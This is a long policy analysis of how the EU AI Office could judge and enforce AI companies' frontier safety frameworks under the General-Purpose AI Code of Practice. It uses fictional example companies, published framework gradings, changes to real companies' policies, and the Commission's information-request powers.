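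The examiner first argues that Measure 4.1 requires "appropriate" tiers. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and a tier that never leads to a safeguard does nothing to mitigate risk. The Code's description of cyber offence also includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, which a model could do long before it could black out three countries.

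Company C also has to justify its tier. The best way to test its justification is to consider the most dangerous model that would still fall below the tier, which might be one that reliably shuts down the grids of two countries. Company C would have to argue in writing that releasing this model with no extra safeguards would be an acceptable risk. In this respect, Company C is easier to challenge than Company A, because its framework makes clear what it would allow.

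The forecast gives the examiner a third way to assess the tier. If Company C estimates that it will reach the tier in 2045, then by its own account the tier will not affect its decisions for almost twenty years. A tier that high would be acceptable at the top of a series if lower tiers led to safeguards sooner.

The examiner can't point to a figure in the Code that Company C has exceeded. Caputo and colleagues describe who sets these levels as a political question that regulators had so far left to the companies. They think governments and the public should answer it. An examiner can reject Company C's reasons as inadequate, but would find it harder to say where the tier should be instead. Comparing it with other companies' tiers might help, since the Code also requires frameworks to be state-of-the-art.

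### How much generality the Code allows

Company A has a reasonable defence. Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description" of the company's processes and of the safeguards at each tier. Tiers, safeguards and safety margins must be "appropriate", and the company is the first to judge whether they are. Measure 3.4 allows qualitative estimates of risk, and a recital on proportionality ties the level of detail in documents to the level of risk.

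The drafting history also helps Company A. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) left key performance indicators out of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and told participants not to expect any in the final version. When the Commission assessed the Code, it noted that they were missing. Kyrychenko and colleagues complain that rules on AI risk assessment have a detailed structure but give too little practical guidance on how to do the assessment. Company A could argue that it can't have failed to meet a standard that nobody wrote down.

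Much of this defence is weaker than it looks. The drafters applied "high-level" to processes and safeguards but not to trigger points or acceptance criteria, for which they required "a description and justification". Company A can therefore describe its safeguards briefly, but it must still make clear when it needs them. The recital on proportionality doesn't help a company whose models are among the best at hacking, because it calls for more detail as the risk rises. The recital on interpretation also counts against Company A, since a tier helps to assess and mitigate systemic risk only if it separates models that need safeguards from models that don't.

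The third draft also supports the AI Office on some points. Its principles were that measures should be specific and hard to circumvent, and that providers should clearly understand how to meet them. The drafters also wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, and they "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead of using indicators. They probably wanted each company to choose suitable measures and account for them, and saw a risk that companies would game a fixed set. But these principles carry limited weight because they are not in the final Code.

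The duty to justify its threshold in writing is the hardest for Company A to evade, because it can't do that without explaining what "significant help" means.

### What the Model Report can add

Company A may reply that the detail is in its Model Reports, and that may be true. The justification in a Model Report must include details of the safety margins, and the company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must also report all test results that matter for understanding the risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.

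An examiner can use this material to find the threshold that the framework lacks. For example, Company A might report that its new model solved 30 percent of a set of hacking challenges, and that the company considers any score below 40 percent to be less than "significant help". The examiner then needs to know when the company chose 40 percent. If it chose the figure before the tests, it had a real threshold and only needs to add it to the framework, but if it chose the figure after seeing the result, it effectively had no tier. There should be a record of when it decided, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk and show them to the AI Office on request.

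The Model Report usually comes too late to prevent a bad decision, because the company only has to provide it by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the company promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The examiner will therefore often be comparing the report with the framework after the model has been released.

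The comparison becomes more useful with each new model. If Company A's next model solves 45 percent of the same challenges, and the company now sets its threshold at 60 percent, the examiner can ask what changed apart from the score. If the company has no good answer, it would seem to be defining "significant help" as more help than its latest model gives.

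## "State of the art" and comparison with other companies' frameworks

The fictional Company A promises in its framework to act once a model gives "significant help" with cyberattacks. It could also defend this wording by pointing out that many real developers write the same way. Thresholds such as "meaningful uplift" were common in the frameworks that large developers had published by late 2025, and few companies explained how much uplift would be meaningful. An examiner who rejects Company A's clause would have to reject much of the industry's wording too.

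Commitment 1 of the Code requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art", and the glossary sets that standard higher than common practice.

### Beyond best practice

In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". They define best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best at a given time for assessing and mitigating those risks.

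To apply these definitions, an examiner has to know what other companies do. The definition of best practice covers all providers of such models, so Meta's methods count even though it refused to sign the Code. The examiner also has to know the research, including methods that no company has adopted. Signatories may rely on international standards that cover the same subjects as the Code, and their Model Reports must explain how far their security matches such standards or comparable guidance. The Code's example of guidance is a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

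The standard also rises over time, because companies must update their frameworks to keep them "at least state-of-the-art". A framework that was good enough in August 2025 may fall short in October 2026 if it hasn't been updated.

The Code requires the state of the art only for the framework as a whole and for the methods of testing models, modelling risks and estimating them. Tiers and safeguards just have to be "appropriate", and under the glossary a company can meet that standard through best practice. But under a recital, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state-of-the-art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a company could use a simpler method for hacking risks if its model is poor at hacking, but not if its model is among the best at it.

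METR reads Commitment 1 as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. It also says it doesn't believe its own example framework is state-of-the-art, so a company that completed and submitted it might still not meet the commitment.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposed seven criteria, with 21 indicators, for grading frameworks. It anticipated that regulators might need to do this grading and advised them to start building the necessary skills because that would take time. It did not grade any companies.

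Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did the most detailed grading since then, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after promising to at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Their 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. Each criterion has a weight within one of four areas, and the four areas count equally.

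A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it, 50 percent if the framework covers it moderately well, and 100 percent if the framework could hardly cover it better. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

| Company | Signed the safety chapter | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
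|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | No | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | No | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
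| NVIDIA | No | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | No | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | No | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| *Median* | | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| *Composite of the best practices* | | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The composite in the last row is an imaginary framework that matches the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. It scores 54 percent, three times the median and 20 points more than Anthropic, the highest-scoring real company. It is useful to the AI Office because everything in it already appears in some company's published framework. However, 16 of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the group the researchers consider the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with weaker models can make ambitious promises more easily, since it may never have to act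 on them.

The low scores don't show that these frameworks breach the Code. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational and note that AI risk management is young compared with risk management in the industries the benchmark draws on. They could grade only whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. Company C's only cyber threshold was a blackout in three countries, but it could have scored quite well because the threshold was precise. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

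Rankings also vary with the method. Meta scores one point more than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a website that rates a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Some of the graded frameworks are now out of date, including Anthropic's, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The newest grading is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers six subjects, including safety frameworks, current harms and what companies tell the public, and the institute also sends companies a survey. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, covered the same six subjects. The index is better suited to comparing companies' overall safety work than to finding weak clauses in a framework.

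### Where the criteria and the Code overlap

Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code, but they leave it to others to compare the two in full. The criteria match the Code well on some points and poorly on others.

| Criterion | Scores | Does the Code require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet | Nine companies at 0%, none above 10% | Yes, through a structured search for risks and open-ended testing |
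| Stop if safeguards are not good enough | Four companies share the top score of 50% | Yes, since a company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
| Internal audit of risk management | Seven at 0%, best 50% | Yes, the company must give someone the job of assurance, with support from internal audit |
| An executive in charge of risk | Eight at 0%, best 75% | Broadly, since a member of management must support and monitor the work |
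| No interference with outside testers' findings | All at 0% | Partly. For testers who examine released models, a company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days |
| Capability thresholds with numbers | Eight at 10% or below | No, thresholds must be measurable but need no number |
| Numerical targets for safeguards, such as attackers getting past them less than 1% of the time | None above 10% | No, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" |
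| A limit on risk that combines probability and severity | None above 10% | No. Companies must estimate both, but may do so in words |
| Outside advice on how much risk to accept | Almost all at 0% | No, companies only have to describe any outside influence on their decisions |

For the first five rows, the examiner can rely on the Code directly and needs the scores only to see which companies have found a solution. For the last four, a low score is not in itself a breach. The AI Office could still cite a criterion from those rows as evidence of the state of the art, but it would have to show that research or practice supports the criterion.

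Two other comparisons start from the Code's measures. In one, from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared them with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found no public framework for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Most of the thresholds were qualitative, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it chose its own. Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold.

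xAI was the exception, with numerical limits for its models. They had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone can check such figures, but they measure how a model behaves, whereas the Code requires tiers based on what a model can do. A model with expert knowledge of biological weapons would stay within xAI's limit as long as it refused 96 percent of the forbidden questions. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI also did not connect its limits to any particular threat or safeguard. An examiner who merely looked for numbers would have rated this framework too highly.

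The other comparison, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses the third draft of the Code, not the final text. It collects passages from the documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, it identifies relevant passages from at least five companies. It does not present this as a finding that any company complies with the law.

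Most measures had precedents in at least five companies, although the median framework scored 18 percent. Both results are possible because the mapping also drew on documents such as model cards, in which companies describe individual models, and a single relevant passage was enough to count as a precedent. Together, the results suggest that companies were familiar with most of what the Code asks for but often promised little of it in their frameworks. This helps the AI Office, since a company can hardly call a measure impractical if five competitors have described doing something similar.

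### When every company is weak on the same point

Comparing frameworks seems to fail when no company sets a good example. None of the 12 companies scored above 10 percent for looking for unknown kinds of risk, so a company that ignores such risks would look little worse than its competitors.

The companies cannot use this as an excuse, because the glossary defines the state of the art to include research as well as practice. Stelling and colleagues cite published methods for open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour without a fixed list of things to find. They also point out that an early version of OpenAI's framework provided for a team to identify new categories of risk, so at least one company once thought it could commit to using such methods. The Code also requires open-ended testing regardless of what other companies do.

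Loss of control is a harder example, because the median score for safeguards against it was 6 percent and the leading companies mostly described research they intended to do, so the methods may not exist yet. Stelling and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the low scores on analysing risks, where even the composite reaches only 39 percent. In governance, the composite reaches 75 percent and the median is 20 percent, so good practices exist that most companies haven't adopted.

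The AI Office can't reasonably demand a method that nobody has invented. But if no one knows how to control a model, the Office can still ask how a company concluded that the model's risk was acceptable. If the whole industry lacks a reliable safeguard, every company needs a larger safety margin.

Some weaknesses that all companies' frameworks share may reflect a problem with the criteria used to judge them. For example, no company promises to keep attackers' success rate below a set percentage, perhaps because the rate depends heavily on who attacks and for how long. Before objecting to a gap that all companies share, the AI Office should check whether the Code covers it or someone has shown how to do better.

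### When one company weakens its text

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared it with version 2.0 and found that several passages had become less precise:

- The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 refers to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".
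- Two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks became one general definition.
- Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety arguments through adversarial testing. Under version 3.0, it "may" update them if it considers this necessary.
- The names of three internal councils gave way to an "appropriate governance function".

The new version also had strengths. It introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, though only an exploratory one, and Google DeepMind was the only one of the 12 companies to cover all four kinds of risk the researchers looked for. xAI's changes between February and August 2025 are harder to defend, because the company dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

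If the AI Office compared frameworks only with one another, each change like this would make the others look better. Best practice can decline in this way because it depends on what companies currently accept. The state of the art is more stable, because an abandoned threshold still shows that a company could write one. For AI research, a precise threshold also remains in OpenAI's framework, which refers to a model that achieves a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

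A company may have a good reason to weaken its framework, such as finding that it couldn't measure the old threshold. Neither company explained enough for outsiders to judge whether it had one. The AI Office at least gets a changelog with each new version from a signatory, and can ask for evidence that the old text didn't work. It should keep every version it receives and compare new filings with the best earlier ones as well as the current ones.

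Clauses that measure risk against competitors are more dangerous, because they can weaken actual safeguards as well as the text. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. OpenAI had a similar clause, and so did Anthropic in the version that the researchers graded. Suppose three companies have such clauses and one releases a model with no filter on biological questions. The second can argue that removing its own filter adds little risk, and the third can then cite both models to make the same argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, objects that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

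The Code has its own rules for comparing models, which count against any claim by a company that the Code permits such clauses because it asks only about risks "stemming from the model". A company may do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the Code was published, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The company must also know enough about how the reference model works, which is rarely the case if the model belongs to a competitor. A careless competitor's product would normally fail these conditions.

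Another company's release does lower the requirements in one case. Under the Code, a company doesn't have to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is free for anyone to download, presumably because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker one.

### Best available or usual practice?

A company could argue that a framework is state-of-the-art if it covers every measure in the Code's safety chapter, in which case the term would add no further requirements. This reading has some support, since the European Commission describes the chapter as outlining state-of-the-art practices and CSET calls it a minimum standard of practice.

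The definition is hard to reconcile with that. A company can't reach the "forefront" by doing what is usual, and even best practice means the methods that companies accept as best, which may be better than the ones most of them use. The duty to keep the framework state-of-the-art would also make little sense if the July 2025 text were always enough.

Requiring a framework to be the best on every point would be too strict a reading of "state of the art". Every company in the study would fail, since the highest score was 34 percent and the composite of best practices scored 54 percent. It is also uncertain whether all of those practices would work together in one company. The forefront can reasonably include several companies with different strengths.

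The AI Office could judge a company by whether it can explain why it has not adopted a better method that is available and relevant to its risks. The Code supports this, because signatories must record why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, and show that record to the AI Office on request. Company A would struggle to explain why it can't measure "significant help" at all, since OpenAI and xAI have both published numerical thresholds.

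### Public summaries and full frameworks

Outside graders work from published texts, whereas the AI Office gets the unredacted framework. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory may remove from the public summary anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Published frameworks can omit the parts that matter most. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic shared its list of worrying weapons capabilities only with selected organisations. Meta withheld details of how an attacker might carry out its threat scenarios. A threshold that seems vague in the public version may be precise in the full document, so outside scores may be too low on the points the AI Office cares about. Mistral AI has signed the Code but was among six companies that had not published the framework they promised in Seoul, so the grading doesn't cover it.

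A company may also have more than one document. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues graded its older policy because they found that policy more comprehensive. The AI Office should check which document a company has filed before relying on anyone's score.

California gives the public more information about some companies' frameworks than the EU does. Its law SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish their frameworks, including how they manage the risks of models they use internally.

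Only the AI Office can compare the full frameworks of all signatories, but it has to treat the filings as confidential, so it can't simply show one company a better threshold from a competitor's unpublished text. It can more safely cite published frameworks and research, or describe the range of practice without naming companies.

### Standards and guidance

A harmonised standard would give the AI Office a benchmark that doesn't depend on companies' current practices. As of October 2026, no such standard appears to be in place for the duties in Article 55, so providers still rely on the Code.

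A harmonised standard could be clearer than "state-of-the-art" but also less demanding. Standards bodies need broad agreement, so they tend to write down what most of an industry already accepts. A company that followed it would get a presumption of conformity even if research had moved on since the standard was published.

In the meantime, RAND's security levels show how an outside document can serve the same purpose. Google DeepMind links its capability thresholds to these levels, which earned it one of only two scores above zero for numerical security targets. METR also uses them in its example framework. An examiner can compare two companies that both aim for RAND's level 3 much more easily than two that promise "strong security".

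Guidance from the AI Office would be quicker than a standard. Under the Commission's existing guidelines on general-purpose models, as quoted by METR, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the main phase of training, and the company must assess systemic risk continuously from then on. A framework that begins testing a month before release is therefore inadequate, even if every competitor does the same. The Office does not yet appear to have issued similar guidance on what makes a framework state of the art.

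To write that guidance, the AI Office would have to keep track of the forefront itself. In July 2025, the Code's drafters warned in the statement published by the Future of Life Institute that the Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. The drafters recommended a technical foresight unit and a way to make emergency updates to the Code in rare cases.

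## Whether a framework is good enough and whether it is followed

Measure 1.3 of the Code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, requires signatories to examine both the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. *Adequacy* is whether the processes and measures in the framework are appropriate to the risks of the company's models, both now and as the company expects to develop, sell and use them over the next 12 months. *Adherence* is whether the company does what its framework says. Signatories must examine both because a company could ignore a framework that meets every requirement for its contents, or faithfully follow one that would let it release a dangerous model.

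### The yearly assessment

Every 12 months from a model's release, a signatory must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it is following it. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the framework's adequacy or its own adherence. A company that plans to give its next model tools that its safeguards can't handle therefore has to reassess before it makes the change. An incident involving another company's model also counts as grounds if the two models are similar and the incident is likely to indicate that the signatory's own risks are unacceptable. The incidents of July 2026 may therefore have obliged companies that had no part in them to reassess.

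The 12 months run from the company's "placing of the model on the market", which leaves some doubt about which model's release counts. If every new model restarted the period, a company that released one every six months would never have to do a yearly assessment. The drafters almost certainly did not intend that, and the Code's recital on interpretation supports counting from the first release.

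To assess adherence, the company lists each departure from the framework since the last assessment, the reasons for it, and any measures needed to keep following the framework. If the company finds a risk of further departures, it must make a remediation plan. Measure 1.3 doesn't specify what the plan must contain or when the company has to complete it.

Little of this reaches the AI Office automatically. Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the Office each new version of the framework with its changelog, but not the assessment, the list of departures or the remediation plan. A company that broke its framework five times but decided the text needed no changes would have nothing to send under this measure. A signatory must report a serious incident to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (METR, 2026). It doesn't have to send the reassessment that follows unless the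 Office asks for it.

The Office can do some checking without the assessment, by comparing the framework with the company's Model Reports.

### What the AI Office can prove

The fictional Company B promised in its framework to apply its Tier 3 safeguards once a model succeeds in 14 of 40 simulated attacks. One of those safeguards is 1,000 hours of outside testing in which testers find no general way around its filters. Suppose its next model succeeds in 17 attacks and the company releases it after 600 hours of testing. If the Model Report gives both figures, the AI Office can use the framework and the Model Report alone to show a breach of Measure 1.2, which requires signatories to implement what their frameworks describe.

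If Company A did the same, the AI Office would have trouble showing a breach, because Company A promised "appropriate safeguards" for models that give "significant help". It could reply that 17 successes aren't significant, or that 600 hours of testing is appropriate.

| Framework | The company follows it | The company doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | The Office can confirm adherence. It can still dispute adequacy, as with Company C's tier for blacking out three countries | The Office can prove the breach by comparing the text with test results and records |
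| Vague | The Office can't confirm adherence, and can object only to the text | The Office can prove a breach only in extreme cases, for example if a company that promised "expert judgement" consulted no experts |

If the AI Office checked only whether companies follow their frameworks, it would catch Company B, which doesn't follow its own, but miss Company A, which follows a framework that isn't good enough. Other companies would then learn to write inadequate frameworks like Company A's.

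When a framework is precise, the AI Office also needs to check whether the company follows it, because the company itself decides whether a model has reached a tier. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's old safety policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher tier. Doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company in that position can appear to follow its framework by repeatedly finding that its models fall just short of the next tier.

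### Do binding promises make companies promise less?

The same incentive supports a broader argument that companies will write less in their frameworks if the law holds them to what they write. The argument has four premises.

1. *Authorities punish broken promises more readily than weak ones.* This is true of some American laws. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether companies followed the required processes, not whether their models are safe. The premise is weaker in the EU, where the Commission can't fine a signatory merely for departing from its framework.

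2. *Companies can choose how much to promise.* On many points they can, since each signatory sets its own tiers, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework showed how easily a company can loosen its text.

3. *Precise promises are riskier.* Anthropic (2026) reported that its preset capability levels turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. A company that may be unable to tell whether it has crossed a line has good reason not to bind itself to one.

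4. *Nothing else rewards precision enough to outweigh the risk.* This is the most doubtful premise. Anthropic believes that its policy pushed its own staff to build better safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months. A company may value those effects, or the trust of its customers, more than it fears a fine.

The Code doesn't leave the contents of a framework entirely to the company. It sets a minimum list of required items, so a company that wrote too little would fail Measure 1.1 whether or not it followed its framework. The adequacy check then applies to whatever the company did write. New York's RAISE Act also sets a higher minimum than California does, because it requires more detailed frameworks.

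Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as models became more capable or competition grew. This argument is convincing for the practice of publishing a framework, but less so for any particular sentence in the framework, which a company can still amend.

The laws are too new to show which side is right. Google DeepMind loosened its framework in September 2025, a month after the EU duties began but before California's law took effect and almost a year before the Commission could impose fines. Fear of penalties may have contributed, but the timing doesn't prove it. The documents companies have written specifically for regulators are better evidence.

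### Separate documents for regulators

OpenAI (2026) announced such a document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. It is both OpenAI's framework under California's law and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI keeps under the Code. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and still uses its older Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

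Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025. It says its Frontier Compliance Framework is for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

The argument about incentives predicts this division, because the division lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that binds it. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that one document could be awkward to use for both purposes. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws and doesn't depend on their computing thresholds.

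The risks covered in these documents support the reply. Anthropic's December 2025 description of its compliance framework did not mention harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but its July 2026 description did. In February 2026, as Williams and Freund note, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy. Its compliance framework therefore covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary policy.

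The minimum has done less to make the framework precise, at least in what OpenAI has published. OpenAI's second cyber tier covers models that give small organisations "substantial capability uplift", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI says it sets test scores in advance that may indicate a model has reached a new tier, but the summary doesn't include them. It has no defined tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. The unredacted framework may fill these gaps. If it doesn't, the AI Office has grounds to object to the text, even if OpenAI follows it faithfully.

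It is less clear which document Anthropic filed. Anthropic says it addresses requirements such as the Code's through public documentation "including" the compliance framework, but it doesn't identify the document it gave the AI Office. The most likely candidate is the compliance framework or a fuller version of it. It is also unclear whether Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI filed the same frameworks they published.

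### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, does not include that commitment.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
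|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that aren't ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
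| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and public safety goals that aren't binding |

The two situations are narrow. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

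Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had, such as filters against questions about biological weapons. It gave several reasons for dropping the pledge:

- If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.
- Uncertain test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered.
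- American politics had turned against regulation.
- Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Anthropic also considered defining its higher safety levels to be easy to comply with, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intent. For a supervisor, that would have been more dangerous than dropping the pledge openly, because the pledge would have stayed in the policy and Anthropic could have claimed to keep it. Williams and Freund also prefer an openly abandoned promise to one that the company wouldn't keep, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They point out that the old pledge was never unconditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

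The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four later versions, up to version 3.4 of 8 July 2026.

### How the Code would apply

If Anthropic had filed the Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework, its doubts about meeting the policy's future requirements would have been reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence would suffer. Measure 1.3 would then have required an assessment. Anthropic would have had to work out how to keep following the policy, and to make a remediation plan if it foresaw that it might fail.

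Measure 1.3 doesn't forbid a company from restoring adherence by changing its framework to promise less, but the new text must still be adequate. Anthropic could easily have supplied the version number, date and reasons that a changelog requires, but its main reason would have been harder to defend. That reason concerned competitors, whereas adequacy depends on the risks of the signatory's own models. Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would make the world less safe, but that doesn't show that its own models' risks are acceptable.

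Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. As a signatory, Anthropic is still committed to this for its models with systemic risk, whichever document it filed. The measure is close to the pledge that Anthropic dropped, and it makes no exception for when competitors are careless. Its weakness is that Anthropic itself decides what is acceptable.

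Anthropic's new risk reports could make that decision harder to defend. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If Anthropic published such a finding but described the same risks as acceptable in its Model Report, the AI Office could ask it to explain the difference. Anthropic might answer that the model's benefits justified the risk, since it weighs the two in its risk reports. But Measure 4.1, which covers how to decide whether risks are acceptable, doesn't mention benefits. A company that publishes no such report is less likely to face the question, so the AI Office should put it to every signatory.

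## Requesting documents and testing models: Articles 91 and 92

The AI Office prefers to start by asking a company questions like that one in a meeting. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office may use its formal powers if these informal dialogues are not sufficient. Under two of those powers, the Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91) and the AI Office can test the model itself (Article 92).

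### How a request for information works

The European Commission's *Article 91* page has the text of the first power. A request goes through these steps:

1. *Choosing what to ask for.* The Commission may request the documentation that the provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.
2. *Talking first, if the AI Office wants to.* The Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before the request goes out, but it doesn't have to.
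3. *Writing the request.* The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum time for the reply.
4. *Answering.* The provider or its representative must reply, through the people whom the law or the company's statutes authorise to represent it. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains fully responsible for what they send.

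The Commission could request a company's framework as additional information, even if the company argued that it is not documentation "drawn up" under Article 55 because that article doesn't mention frameworks. It could request internal test manuals, meeting minutes and drafts in the same way. The main limit is that the information must be necessary. The Commission could easily defend a request for the test plan behind one risk tier, but not a request for every email that mentions safety.

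Article 91 also applies only to the provider, so the Commission can't use it to make an outside testing firm or a former employee answer questions. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviews with staff or inspections of offices. The AI Office therefore depends on testers and current or former staff to come forward with what they know. The Commission has set up a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on providers' models.

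A company that ignores a request or sends a false or incomplete answer risks a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, the usual maximum under Article 101. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for this, 1 percent or €7.5 million, but the text of Article 101 that the European Commission publishes does not include it.

The threat of a fine works only if the question is precise. Suppose the Commission asks the fictional Company A to "describe how you assess cyber risk". Company A could reply with three pages about its experts and their caution, and the answer would be complete. This version is harder to avoid:

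> For each hacking test, state the score at which you would have added safeguards to your latest model, the date you chose that score, and the document that records the choice. If you did not choose a score before the test, say so.

The last sentence matters most because it requires Company A to either admit that it had no threshold or claim that it had one. If the claim is false, the Commission can fine the company for it without having to prove the framework was inadequate.

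### What signatories have already promised

The AI Office doesn't need Article 91 to read a signatory's framework, since signatories promise in the Code to send it.

| Document | From a signatory | From a company outside the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The company sends it unredacted, with every new version | Only if the company has one, and either volunteers it or gets a request |
| Report on a model's risks | The company sends the Model Report, normally by release | The company should report its measures, in a form of its own choosing |
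| Records of key decisions on risk | The company has promised to show them if asked | The Commission can request them under Article 91 |
| Yearly check of the framework | The AI Office has to ask for it | There may be no such check |

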